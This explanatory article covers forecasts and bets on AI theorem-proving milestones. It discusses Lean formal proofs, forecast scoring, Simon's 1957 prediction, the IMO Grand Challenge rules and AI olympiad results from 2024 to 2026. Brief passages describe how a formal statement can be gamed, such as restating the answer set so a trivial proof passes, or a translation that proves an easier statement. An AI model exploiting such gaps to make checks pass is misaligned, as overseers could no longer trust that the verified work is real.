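# Forecasts and bets on AI theorem-proving milestones, and how they fared

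## What are the milestones, and how is a forecast about one judged?

Automated theorem proving uses computer programs to find proofs of mathematical statements. The field dates from the 1950s, but for most of its history the programs did well only in narrow areas of logic, algebra and geometry. Since 2019, as machine learning has entered the field, researchers, users of forecasting websites and gamblers have attached dates and probabilities to achievements such as an AI system reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad or proving a conjecture that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Mathematics suits such forecasts better than most subjects because a proof is right or wrong, contests publish their marks, and mathematicians drew up their lists of famous open problems without AI in mind.

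### Formal and natural-language proofs

Mathematicians ordinarily write a proof in prose mixed with symbols, and other mathematicians read it and decide whether it holds. This is a natural-language proof. Here is one for the statement that the sum of two even numbers is even:

> Let m and n be even. Then m = a + a and n = b + b for some whole numbers a and b. So m + n = (a + b) + (a + b), which is even.

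The reader fills in small steps without noticing, such as the right to reorder a sum. A proof assistant is a program that checks every step, down to the axioms. Most recent AI work uses one called Lean, in which the same theorem looks like this:

```lean
theorem sum_of_evens (m n : ℕ) (hm : Even m) (hn : Even n) :
    Even (m + n) := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨a + b, by omega⟩
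```

The first two lines state the theorem that if the natural numbers m and n are even, then so is m + n. `hm` and `hn` are the assumptions that m and n are even. The two `obtain` lines extract the numbers a and b. The last line gives a + b as the number whose double is m + n, and `omega`, a built-in procedure for simple arithmetic, confirms the equation. If any of this failed, Lean would reject the proof. The definition of `Even` comes from Mathlib, the library of mathematics that volunteers have written in Lean. Mathlib already contains this theorem, so an experienced user would cite it in one line.

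Lean checks that a formal proof establishes the statement it was given, but a person still has to check that this statement matches the original problem. If whoever translated a contest problem into Lean left out a condition, the machine may have proved an easier problem or a different one.

Formalization means rewriting a known theorem and its proof so that a proof assistant can check them, and it has been slow work. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey, cites three landmark cases, the Four Color Theorem and the Odd Order Theorem in the proof assistant Rocq, and the Kepler Conjecture in two others, HOL Light and Isabelle. Experts had to specify the statements, build libraries of background results, and write and maintain the proofs. Autoformalization uses an AI system to do this work. Much of the early optimism about AI mathematicians rested on autoformalization, because a system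 that could translate the existing literature would have a large body of checked mathematics to learn from and an automatic way to check its own attempts.

### From contests to open problems

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is an annual contest for pre-university students, with up to six from each country. Contestants have four and a half hours to work on three problems on each of two consecutive days. The six problems are worth seven points each, so a perfect score is 42. Contestants write natural-language proofs, and human graders award partial credit.

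About one olympiad contestant in twelve receives a gold medal, so the cutoff depends on how hard the exam is. It was 24 points in 2021, equivalent to a little over three complete solutions, and 35 points in 2025, equivalent to five. Anyone who forecasts "olympiad gold" before the students sit the exam therefore doesn't know what score it will require.

The William Lowell Putnam Competition is for undergraduates in North America. Contestants attempt twelve problems, worth ten points each, in two three-hour sessions on one December day. The problems include university-level mathematics and the marking is strict. In many years the median contestant scores two points or fewer out of 120. The Putnam has no gold medal, so a forecaster who wants a threshold has to choose between matching the five highest scorers, who become Putnam Fellows, matching the winner, and reaching a fixed score.

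The milestones other than contests have no exam paper. They are listed below in rough order of difficulty for humans.

| Milestone | What decides it | What people can dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold | Marks against that year's cutoff | Time limits, who graded, whether the AI received the problems in formal language |
| Top Putnam score | Marks against the best contestants | Which threshold, official or unofficial grading |
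| Formalizing a known major theorem | A proof assistant | Whether the formal statement is faithful, how much people helped |
| A publishable new theorem | Editors and referees | How good the journal must be, how much of the work was the machine's |
| A famous open problem | Mathematicians, or a proof assistant | Which problems count as famous |

The order of these milestones is less certain than it looks. Formalizing a great theorem takes stamina and a good library more than new ideas, and a student who could win the Putnam might find the work more tedious than hard. Machines also don't have to reach the milestones in the order people do. In 1996 a program settled the Robbins problem, a question in algebra open since the 1930s, when no program had any hope of an olympiad medal. Forecasters who expected machines to master contests before research were making an assumption that the field's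 history had already put in doubt.

### What a forecast contains

A forecast that anyone can score needs an event, a date, a probability, and resolution criteria, which are the written conditions for deciding whether the event counts as having happened. The forecast "70% that an AI system reaches olympiad gold by the end of 2025" lacks resolution criteria. It doesn't specify whether the system must work within the students' time limit, whether it may receive the problems in Lean, or whose marking counts. The IMO Grand Challenge, proposed in 2019, was partly an attempt to set such conditions in advance.

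Good resolution criteria take work and can still fail. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) gives a historical annulment rate of about 8% for Metaculus, a leading forecasting platform, where annulment means that the platform cancels the question and scores nobody. A human expert took an average of 13 minutes per question to settle a sample of 100 questions written by the paper's software, and annulled three because the data their criteria relied on never appeared.

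Prediction markets are one of the two main ways probabilities reach the public. Traders buy and sell a contract that pays, say, one dollar if the event happens and nothing if it does not. At a price of 30 cents, a trader expects to profit from buying only if they think the chance is above 30%, so observers read the price as a probability of about 30%. This reading is approximate because fees, thin trading and the cost of locking up money for years can all keep the price away from what traders believe, and some markets use play money.

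Metaculus members enter probabilities instead of trading contracts. On a yes-or-no question, the platform usually summarizes these with a median that gives recent entries more weight, so a displayed 30% means that roughly half of the weight lies above 30% and half below. On a question about a date, each member draws a probability curve over the coming years, and the platform merges the curves. The median of the merged curve is the date before which the crowd puts half of its probability. People often misread this number. A median of 2030 means the crowd thinks the event is as likely to happen before 2030 as to happen later or never. If the same curve put 20% on the years up to 2026 and the event happened in 2026, the result would be mildly surprising, and calling the forecast "four years off" would ignore most of the information in it.

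### Scoring

The Brier score is the squared distance between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. For a forecast of 80%:

- the event happens: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
- the event does not happen: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64

Answering 50% to every question gives a Brier score of 0.25, and lower scores are better. Bosse and colleagues tested language models from 2025 on 1,499 questions about current affairs and business. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 0.134, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 0.179. About 29% of the questions resolved yes, so answering 29% every time would have scored about 0.21.

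The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Higher is better, and zero is perfect. With logarithms to base 2, the same forecast of 80% earns:

- the event happens: log₂ 0.8 = −0.32
- the event does not happen: log₂ 0.2 = −2.32

Scores are measured in bits. When an event happens, a forecaster who gave it twice the probability that another did scores exactly one bit better, as with 16% against 8%.

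Under both scores, forecasters expect to do best by announcing the probability they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance is q but announces p. The expected Brier score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². Its slope with respect to p is 2(p − q), so the score is lowest, and therefore best, when p equals q. The logarithmic score has the same property. The two scores differ sharply when a forecast near 0 or 1 turns out wrong. If an event happens, a forecast of 1% gets a Brier score of 0.980 and a forecast of 0.1% gets 0.998. Their logarithmic scores are −6.6 and −10.0 bits, and a forecast of zero would score minus infinity. The choice of score matters for AI milestones because several of the most interesting forecasts gave small probabilities to things that came true.

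With either score, a single outcome is weak evidence of whether a forecaster is well calibrated, that is, whether events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Bosse and colleagues point out that each question yields only one outcome, and either outcome is compatible with a 70% chance. If the true chance on every question is 70%, a forecaster who says 70% gains on average only 0.03 bits per question over one who says 60%, so it would take about 140 independent questions to build up odds of 20 to 1 in favor of the better forecaster. Mathematics milestones are few, and they are far from independent, since one strong model can settle several in the same season.

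A single outcome can still separate two people who disagreed sharply. If one gave an event a 50% chance and the other gave it 1%, and it happened, the outcome favors the first forecast by 50 to 1, or 5.6 bits. That is good evidence about who had the better view of this question, but weak evidence about how either person would do on the next hundred questions.

### The first dated prediction

The earliest well-known forecast of a theorem-proving milestone dates from November 14, 1957, soon after the field began. Herbert Simon gave a talk, written with Allen Newell, at the banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. He predicted that within ten years "a digital computer will discover and prove an important new ..." He also predicted that, in the same period, a computer would be world chess champion unless the rules barred it, a computer would write music that critics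 found aesthetically valuable, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of qualitative statements about them. The talk was published as Simon and Newell (1958), *Heuristic Problem Solving*, and Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reproduces the central passages.

Simon and Newell already had a working program, the Logic Theory Machine of 1956, which proved theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on the logical foundations of mathematics. According to *A fully automatic problem solver with human-style output* (2013), they had watched how they themselves proved theorems, drawn rules of thumb from this and programmed them. Simon stressed to the audience that the program found proofs and did not merely verify them, and warned that successful examples of such programs were "still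 very few". The two also submitted a paper to the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* with the program as co-author, but the journal rejected it, as Gigerenzer and Goldstein recount in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*.

The mathematician Richard Bellman criticized Simon and Newell's predictions in a *Letter to the Editor* (1958), sarcastically offering forecasters a "Principle of Optimism" under which they should never make negative predictions. He also thought it irresponsible to speak of machines that think, learn and create without defining those words. Simon and Newell answered him point by point in their own *Letter to the Editor* (1958), saying that they meant the words in the same sense people use for human beings. A Fortune article (1958) made a safer forecast. It said it was possible that a computer would "someday" discover and prove a brand-new theorem, which cannot be proved wrong because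 it has no date.

Simon and Newell gave a date, which passed with no such theorem, but they gave no probability or resolution criteria. If "will" stands for 90%, their Brier score on the theorem is 0.81, and their logarithmic score is −3.3 bits. Whether the prediction came true late, and when, took longer to settle. In *Computational Discovery in Pure Mathematics*, Colton reviewed the candidates as of 2002 and found none that fully met the prediction. Theorem provers had proved important results, most notably the Robbins theorem, but people had posed the question and done much of the preparatory theory. Programs such as Graffiti had made conjectures that interested mathematicians but had not proved them. A few results about groups and quasigroups had been produced without human help, but the mathematical community did not regard them as important.

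Whether the theorem prediction has come true depends on what "discover" means. Colton took it to mean that the computer must find the statement as well as the proof, so a program that proved a famous human conjecture would still not fulfil the prediction. If finding the proof is enough, the Robbins proof fulfilled it in 1996, 29 years late. On that reading, it was late by almost as much as the chess prediction, which came true 30 years late in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov.

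Colton explained the missed forecast partly by citing Simon, who complained that the field had dropped rules of thumb for exhaustive methods, which become too slow on hard problems. Colton also said that mathematicians did not much want the tools. One of the few mathematicians who regularly used the theorem prover Otter had never run it, but sent problems to its author, who emailed back the proofs.

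When asked about his chess forecast in an email exchange with Rapaport, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (1998), Simon called his four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would have made them again for the same reasons. Pamela McCorduck, a friend who had interviewed Simon for a history of AI, wrote in the *Herbert Simon* chapter of *This Could Be Important* that she was not entirely convinced by the explanation of why the predictions failed.

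Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early AI forecasts to their original sources for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, found that popular accounts often exaggerate the hype of the period. He also found that the failure of the period's optimism was well known and that researchers in the field remembered it. After about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect, and by the 1980s older researchers were cautioning younger ones against claiming too much.

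## What did the IMO Grand Challenge demand, and has any system met it?

The IMO Grand Challenge was an attempt to set criteria for when an AI had achieved olympiad gold, years before any system came close. Simon and Newell never wrote down such criteria for their prediction. Daniel Selsam, then at Microsoft Research, created the challenge in 2019 with a committee that included Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who promotes the use of Lean. AI systems have since passed the gold-medal threshold, some with perfect scores, but no known system has met all the rules the committee proposed.

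### The proposed rules

On its page, IMO Grand Challenge, the committee gave the goal as an AI that can win a gold medal in the competition. It proposed these conditions:

- The AI receives each problem in Lean and must return a proof in Lean. The committee called this format formal-to-formal and chose it to remove ambiguity about scoring.
- Lean's kernel, the small core of the program that makes the final check, must be able to verify each proof within 10 minutes. The committee reckoned that a human judge spends about that long on a student's solution.
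- A problem earns full marks or nothing.
- The AI has 4.5 hours for each set of three problems, as the students do, but may use any amount of hardware in that time.
- The AI must be open-source, easy to reproduce, and public before the first day of the contest.
- The AI may not query the internet.
- The AI must earn enough points for a gold medal, had it been a human contestant.

Because the Grand Challenge gives no partial credit, an AI's score is always a multiple of seven, and it must reach the first multiple at or above the gold cutoff. In 2024 the cutoff was 29 points. A student could reach that with four complete solutions and one point on a fifth problem, but an AI under the Grand Challenge rules would have needed five complete solutions. In 2021, when the cutoff was 24, four would have been enough.

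The 10-minute limit on checking time restricts the proofs an AI can submit. A machine can write thousands of tiny steps that no student would have time for, and it can use advanced theorems that no student would know. But it has to include a proof of any theorem it uses from outside the accepted background, such as Sturm's method for counting the real roots of a polynomial, and the kernel has to check everything within the limit.

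Releasing the system before the contest stops its developers from adjusting it after seeing the problems, and lets outsiders rerun it. The hardware rule is looser, because a company could run ten thousand machines on each problem at once and still comply.

The committee called all this a preliminary proposal and said it would seek broad consensus on the protocol. The proposal didn't specify who would translate the problems into Lean. Joseph Myers, a Lean contributor who was not on the committee, wrote in January 2023 that independent people should agree on the Lean statements before the contest. He also wanted entrants to announce in advance that they were taking part, because otherwise the public would hear only from those who did well.

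### Problems that ask for an answer

Many olympiad problems ask contestants to find something and then prove that they have found it. Problem 4 of 2019 is one. It asks for all pairs of positive integers k and n such that

> k! = (2ⁿ − 1)(2ⁿ − 2)(2ⁿ − 4)⋯(2ⁿ − 2ⁿ⁻¹).

The only solutions are k = 1, n = 1 and k = 3, n = 2. In Lean, one could pose the problem with two blanks, each marked by the placeholder `sorry`:

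```lean
def answer : Set (ℕ × ℕ) := sorry

theorem imo_2019_p4 :
    {(k, n) : ℕ × ℕ | 0 < k ∧ 0 < n ∧
      (k.factorial : ℤ) = ∏ i ∈ Finset.range n, ((2 : ℤ) ^ n - 2 ^ i)} = answer := by
  sorry
```

The AI should replace the `sorry` in the top line with the set {(1, 1), (3, 2)} and the one in the last line with a proof. But it could also fill the top blank with "the set of all pairs of positive integers that satisfy the equation." The theorem would then state that a set equals itself, and Lean would accept a one-word proof. A human grader would give this no marks, but Lean does not reject it because the two descriptions define the same set, so there is no logical difference between answering the question and restating it.

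The alternative is to write the correct answer into the theorem and ask only for the proof. This makes the problem easier, sometimes much easier, since finding the answer can be a large part of the work. When Lacker (2020) asked in *Current status?*, on the Lean community's forum, how the challenge was going, another user raised this issue. Johan Commelin, a mathematician who works on Mathlib, replied that much discussion had produced no satisfactory solution.

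The difficulty affects a large part of the exam. Myers (2025), in *IMO 2025 problem statements*, published Lean versions of that year's six problems and noted that all five outside geometry were of the "determine" type. He left both the answer and the proof blank for the solver to fill in. This format still needs a person to decide whether what the solver enters counts as an answer.

### The committee goes quiet

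Quanta Magazine described the team's plan in 2020. Mathematicians would write detailed formal proofs of past olympiad problems, the team would extract general strategies from them, and an AI system would learn to search among those strategies. Selsam said that training on the proofs alone would not work because nothing at the level of single steps carries over to the next problem. In the thread that Lacker started, Buzzard said that the committee wanted a good collection of formalized olympiad problems but that Mathlib had "very few."

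Selsam hoped to make the challenge "the ImageNet of the 2020s" (quoted in Rute, 2021, *The Aim and Timeline IMO Grand Challenge*). ImageNet was the image-recognition benchmark whose yearly contest helped turn AI research toward neural networks in the 2010s. By January 2023 Selsam had changed jobs and thought that formal methods had become the underdog at the olympiad. Jason Rute, a regular on the forum, called the challenge more of an idea than a concrete plan. Buzzard wrote that he was on the committee and that, as far as he knew, it was not active.

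Two years later, *Suggested formalization conventions* (Myers, 2025) proposed common rules for stating olympiad problems in Lean, but Myers didn't know of anyone who planned to run a formal-to-formal contest. So nobody ever set an official Lean exam or appointed a jury to declare the challenge won. One can only compare the proposed rules with results that companies and researchers announced for their own reasons.

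### 2024: one point short

Google DeepMind (2024) announced the first result close to a gold medal. Its systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 earned full marks on four of the six problems of the 2024 contest. They scored 28 points, one below the gold cutoff of 29, which 58 of the 609 students reached. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, and AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem in its own specialized language.

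AlphaProof's approach was closer to the formal-to-formal format than anything the leading laboratories did in the next year. People translated the problems into formal language, but the system found the answers to the "determine" problems itself. In the discussion of Myers's Lean statements, Rute recalled that a language model proposed many candidate answers, the system turned them into Lean, and AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each one. It could disprove most wrong candidates quickly and then concentrate on the plausible ones.

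The systems took too long, solving one problem within minutes but needing up to three days for others. After Wieser (2024) shared the news on the Lean forum in *IMO results from Google DeepMind*, Buzzard asked whether anyone can claim a silver medal after spending three days on one problem, and remarked that the students would also have solved far more in that time. He added that the result far surpassed the previous state of the art. The systems were also not open, and although they were one point short of gold under the usual scoring, the all-or-nothing rule left them a whole problem short.

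### 2025: gold in natural language

In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced a score of 35 out of 42, exactly the gold cutoff, with complete solutions to the same five problems. Google DeepMind (2025) used an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, which read the problems and wrote its proofs in natural language within the 4.5-hour limit. IMO graders marked those proofs.

OpenAI used an experimental reasoning model that worked in two 4.5-hour sessions without tools or internet access, according to the company's announcement, reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*. Scientific American reported that three former IMO medalists graded the proofs and that 26 of the 630 students beat the AI, five of them with perfect scores. About two months earlier, the IMO had invited OpenAI to take part in a formal version of the contest, in Lean. OpenAI declined because it was working on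 general reasoning in natural language, according to a post by its researcher Noam Brown that Willison quotes.

These two results met the time limit that AlphaProof had missed, and the score. They failed the Lean and open-source rules completely.

Other companies did use Lean in 2025. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* reported that the start-up Harmonic had posted its system Aristotle's formal proofs for five problems, and that ByteDance had four from its Seed-Prover. ByteDance later raised its total to five. Both systems were closed. In *Harmonic*, a discussion that Meiburg (2025) opened during Harmonic's broadcast, Myers observed that the file shown as Aristotle's input seemed to include the answers. If so, Aristotle worked on an easier version of the exam than AlphaProof had the year before.

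Open provers for Lean already existed by the 2025 contest. Around that time, Rute pointed out on the forum that anyone could run Goedel-Prover-V2, a model with downloadable weights, on the new problems. He didn't expect anyone to, because doing it properly would be expensive and complicated. In November 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeekMath-V2, which achieved the first well-known open-weight result at gold level. It solved five of the 2025 problems, but it wrote its proofs in natural language rather than Lean, and it came out four months after the contest.

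### Were the 2025 problems hard enough to matter?

*We didn't learn much from the IMO*, by the research group Epoch AI, argues that careful observers learned little from the gold medals of 2025, based on the difficulty of the individual problems. Olympiad coaches rate problems on an informal difficulty scale known as MOHS. In May 2025, two months before the contest, Google announced that Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Think had solved a problem from the USA's national olympiad rated 30, or "medium-hard." That problem required careful use of background knowledge and some depth, but nothing very unusual, and older models had come close to solving similar ones. The five IMO problems that the AI systems solved were no harder. All the systems failed the sixth, which was much harder.

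Anyone who had followed these tests could therefore have expected a score of about 35, and it was partly luck that 35 was enough for gold. If two of the six problems had been as hard as the last one, the same systems would have solved four, and whether that earned gold would have depended on how low the students' scores were.

Some evidence from the time supports Epoch AI. The independent project MathArena ran publicly available models on the 2025 problems as soon as they appeared. One forum user noted that, on a generous reading, the models got each of the first five right at least some of the time. But their total scores were low. A contestant has to produce five complete proofs in one sitting, and a model that solves each problem only now and then will rarely do so. The new systems of July 2025 were much more reliable, even if they could not solve harder problems than their predecessors.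 The sixth problem has stayed hard for formal systems. As late as November 2026, Eureka, an open-weight Lean prover that had solved 670 of 672 problems from past Putnam competitions, failed to solve it.

### 2026: perfect scores

The 2026 contest took place in Shanghai in July. Huawei announced that its system Celia had scored 42 out of 42, and the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu (RedNote) announced the same score for its model dots-note-3.0. Chen (2026) reported the RedNote result on July 22 in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*. Seven of the 666 students also had perfect scores. According to AFP, companies had a set time to submit their work and received the problems only after the students had sat the exam. Xiaohongshu said that the rules prohibited human intervention and that the IMO's organizers graded the solutions.

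The investor Deedy Das then gave the problems to four models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI. He reported that all four got full marks and concluded that the best AI models were now well beyond olympiad mathematics.

A cheaper test better shows where open-weight models stood. The company behind the coding tool Cline ran eight models on the 2026 problems and used AI graders that were not told which model had written each proof. Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* reports that the gold cutoff was 29 points and that DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 30 for about 12 cents. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 42, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 35, seven points fewer than in Das's test. These scores are favorable because Cline made several attempts with every model and kept the best score on each problem.

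The Grand Challenge gives no partial credit, which would change these results. DeepSeek V4 Flash solved three problems completely and earned its other nine points from partial solutions, so its score would fall from 30 to 21. Kimi K3 solved four completely and would fall from 35 to 28. Neither would have won gold. Claude Fable 5, a closed model from Anthropic, would fall from 41 to 35 and still win gold.

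### Formal results on the 2026 problems

Systems that write Lean did just as well in 2026. The start-up Axiom Math published Lean statements and proofs of all six problems by its system AxiomProver, but did not make the system open. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) also reports Lean proofs of all six, by a system called EasyProver. It runs on the closed model Claude Fable 5, which hands parts of a proof to copies of itself. Each copy works separately and returns a finished proof, a counterexample or partial findings.

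The most interesting candidates are those anyone can download. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes HOA, a system in which one copy of a language model writes a Lean proof and another reviews it. The reviewer is given the problem and the finished attempt but not the writer's reasoning, which makes it less likely to repeat the same mistake. A separate program, Comparator, then confirms that the theorem hasn't been changed and has Lean's kernel check the proof. With Kimi K3 as the language model, HOA proved all six problems in Lean. HOA's code and Kimi K3's weights are public.

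HOA with Kimi K3 comes closer to satisfying the rules than any other known system, but Zhang and colleagues published it in October, three months after the contest. Although Das's test shows that Kimi K3 was already in use in July, the rule applies to the whole AI, including the surrounding program, which accounts for much of what HOA can do. It is also uncertain whether HOA would have finished within two sessions of 4.5 hours. Zhang and colleagues took their Lean versions of the problems from Axiom Math, which had attempted the exam itself, whereas Myers had wanted independent people to agree on the statements beforehand. If those statements included any answers that the students had to find, HOA had an easier task than the students.

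*Eureka* (Ganguly, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a free proving service that came close by a different route. Eureka runs on a university supercomputer, with open code and an open-weight model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. It proved five of the six 2026 problems in Lean, which is worth 35 points, enough for gold without partial credit. The paper appeared in November. DeepSeek released the model in September, when solutions had been online for two months, so unlike a model made public before the first day of the contest, it could have learned from them.

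Eureka also had no time limit. Each run could take up to 10,000 turns, and when one failed, the researchers started another from the saved work. For the 2026 problems it solved, the median total time was 105 minutes, so a good part of the work would have fitted into the students' schedule. But on 24 recent problems from the IMO and the Putnam, the first recorded run solved only 5, and further runs brought the total to 22.

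*MechGeo* (2026) describes a system that took the 2026 geometry problem in ordinary language, stated it in Lean and proved it in about 82 minutes, using closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The Lean statement was more general than the original because it allowed certain points to lie on the edge of a triangle as well as strictly inside it. Proving the more general statement also proves the original, but proving a narrower one would not have solved the problem.

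Another open system shows how easily a change in the wrong direction can go unnoticed. Leang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Magenta*, reported in September that a small open-weight model had solved all six 2026 problems with the help of other models that translate, judge and prove. Magenta starts from the problem in ordinary language and writes its own Lean statement, so the format is not formal-to-formal. To keep the translation from making the problem easier, one of the models compares the statement with the original and rejects it if the two don't match. When Leang and colleagues switched this judge off for 30 problems from the AIME, an American contest with numerical answers, Magenta produced 11 verified proofs, 5 of them for wrong answers. With the judge on, it produced 19, none for a wrong answer.

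Goedel-Architect, an open formal system that can run entirely on open-weight models, came out in June 2026, a month before that year's contest. Ganguly and colleagues' comparison of systems contains no result for it on the 2026 problems. It proved only four of the 2025 problems, with help from a closed Google model. So the software for a legitimate entry was available in time, but it was probably not strong enough for gold.

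The table sets the main results against the rules. Its second column counts only complete solutions. A dash marks a point that is unclear.

| System | Complete solutions | Formal-to-formal | Within 4.5 hours per session | Open | Public before the contest | No internet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 (2024) | 4, no gold | Yes, partly outside Lean | No, up to three days | No | No | – |
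| Gemini Deep Think (2025) | 5, gold | No | Yes | No | No | – |
| OpenAI's model (2025) | 5, gold | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Aristotle (2025) | 5, gold | Yes, perhaps with answers supplied | – | No | No | – |
| Seed-Prover (2025) | 4, later 5 | Yes | – | No | No | – |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 (2025) | 5, gold | No | – | Weights | No | – |
| Celia and dots-note-3.0 (2026) | 6, gold | No | A set limit, length unclear | – | – | – |
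| AxiomProver (2026) | 6, gold | Yes | – | No | No | – |
| EasyProver (2026) | 6, gold | Yes | – | No | No | – |
| Magenta (2026) | 6, gold | No, writes its own statements | – | Weights | No | – |
| HOA with Kimi K3 (2026) | 6, gold | Yes | – | Code and weights | No | – |
| Eureka (2026) | 5, gold | Yes | No limit | Code and weights | No | Yes, apart from a search tool |

The table has no column for the 10-minute limit on checking because the limit applies only to the Lean proofs, and anyone can test it on the public ones, which include Harmonic's and Axiom Math's. The limit has not decided any case so far, since every system in the table fails at least one of the other rules. Little is known about the two Chinese systems from July 2026, but their solutions went to human graders, so they fail the requirement to use Lean.

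### Should the rules bend?

On the day Google DeepMind announced its 2025 result, the Lean community argued about whether it met the challenge. Thaman (2025), in *gdm claims gold medal*, opened the discussion by calling the result very impressive but saying that a proprietary model did not qualify. A user named Ad Astra replied that the committee could relax the open-source rule, and perhaps the Lean rule too. As Ad Astra understood it, the Lean rule was meant to let others verify the proofs independently, and the IMO's graders had now done so. Google had also said it would let selected mathematicians try the model, so committee members could ask for access and test it themselves.

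Thaman answered that nobody can waive criteria afterward if everyone agreed on them beforehand. This is a good principle for a forecast, but it fits the Grand Challenge imperfectly because the committee had labelled its rules preliminary and never finished them. Eric Wieser, who had announced the AlphaProof result the year before, knew of nobody who claimed to have met the conditions. He also suspected that the wider public saw the Lean requirement as a strange restriction. Rute had already written in 2023 that he would hate to see a solution rejected only for being in natural language.

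Buzzard refused to relax the rules. He wrote that he wanted to promote proof assistants and open-source methods, and that the intent of the challenge was "absolutely to demand the use of interactive theorem provers and open source methods." If so, the rules had a purpose beyond fair scoring, and good human grading could not replace them.

Ad Astra makes a stronger case for an exception to the Lean rule than to the openness rule. Expert graders can stand in for Lean in judging whether a proof is correct, but nothing replaced openness in 2025. According to Scientific American, the IMO's president cautioned that the organizers could not validate the methods behind the AI results. Outsiders could not repeat the runs either. The argument for an exception has since become much weaker, because HOA and Eureka show that an open system can reach gold in Lean. A team that wants to meet the original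 rules in 2027 mainly has to publish its system in time and stay within the time limit.

### The AIMO Prize

In November 2023 the trading firm XTX Markets launched a successor to the challenge, the AIMO Prize, a $10 million fund to encourage open AI models that can reason mathematically. Half of the fund is a grand prize for the first model that enters an approved competition and performs at the standard of an IMO gold medal. Smaller progress prizes reward steps toward that standard. To collect any prize, participants must share their work publicly under the organizers' protocol.

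The prize kept the Grand Challenge's openness requirement but dropped the requirement to use Lean. Models receive and answer problems in ordinary language. Renshaw (2023) pointed out this difference in *AI Math Olympiad Prize*, posted to the Lean forum on the day of the launch. He still expected formal methods to be the best way to win, and he welcomed the requirement to share models. Buzzard supported the prize and became one of its advisers.

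In its first three progress prize rounds, AIMO avoided having to grade proofs by asking questions with whole-number answers, which a computer can mark. In December 2025, during the third round, the forum post *Kaggle, 38/50 already via open models, $2M prize fund* (Deleted User 968128, 2025) reported that entrants had already answered 38 of 50 questions correctly. First place was worth about $270,000, and a score of 47 would win almost $1.6 million. The competition limited the size of the models, so these scores understate what the best open-weight models could do at the time.

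The organizers have since moved closer to the real exam, which requires proofs rather than just correct answers. In June 2026 the AIMO Prize (2026) announced a competition in which experts grade proofs for six IMO-style problems. It admits only models based on the OLMo, SmolLM and Apertus families, whose developers publish their training data and methods as well as the weights. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash do not meet this standard of openness. A gold-level score counts toward the grand prize only if a model earns it in a competition the organizers have approved, so private tests such as Das's and Cline's do not count.

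## Why were formal provers expected to reach olympiad gold first?

The Grand Challenge required Lean so that scoring would be fair, but its founder, Selsam, also doubted that any system could win without it. Shin (2020), in *Non-F2F format*, asked the Lean forum whether a contest that began and ended in natural language would have scientific value. Selsam replied that winning gold that way, without solving the problems formally inside the system, would be amazing, "but I don't know anybody who thinks this is plausible." Shin didn't think it was plausible either, and was only proposing to add translation before and after a formal solver.

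Neither approach worked at the time. Another participant in the discussion said that AI without a prover couldn't do long division. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, told Quanta Magazine in 2020 that if Lean entered that year's contest, "we'd probably get a zero" (*At the Math Olympiad, Computers Prepare to Go for the Gold*).

### The case for a proof checker

The most obvious reason to prefer formal proofs was that they are easier to grade. In a set of slides titled *The IMO Grand Challenge*, Selsam (2020) listed the advantages: formal problems are unambiguous, a machine can check the solutions, and the AI does not have to imitate human writing. Selsam also told Shin that in the long run it is much easier to write a formal statement than to check a natural-language proof by hand. Myers pointed out in 2023 that the IMO does not publish the mark schemes it uses for students, so outsiders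 cannot reliably reproduce its marking of a prose proof.

A checker also helps with training. A model proposes proofs, Lean accepts or rejects them, and training on the accepted proofs improves the model so it can try harder problems. OpenAI's *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems* describes how the company used this loop in February 2022 to build a prover for school competition problems, including two adapted from the IMO. AlphaProof combined Lean with AlphaZero, the learning method behind Google DeepMind's game-playing programs. *AlphaProof and the IMO*, written before the 2025 contest, suggested that the formal verifier might make AlphaProof easier to scale up. With language models that wrote prose, developers could automatically mark a numerical answer but not the argument for it, so they relied on short answers. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?*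 gave this reliance as a reason the models struggled with proofs.

The same checker is useful during the exam. Jiang's *Blind Speculation about IMO 2025* (2025) pointed out that perfect verification lets a formal system spend huge amounts of computing on search. The system can generate thousands of attempts and keep the one that Lean accepts, whereas a system writing prose has to judge for itself which attempt is right.

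Finally, chatbots could produce fluent nonsense. In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, Commelin wrote that it had strengthened his belief that he should trust computer-generated proofs only if a machine had verified them, because it was "way too good at bullshitting." That July, an IMO coordinator, one of the officials who mark the students' work, gave ChatGPT the contest's first problem. According to Myers, it produced "a load of nonsense" and didn't even guess the answer.

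### What the formal route asked of people

Selsam's slides show how much of the work in the original plan would have fallen to human experts. One example is an inequality from a junior Balkan olympiad. For positive a, b and c, prove that

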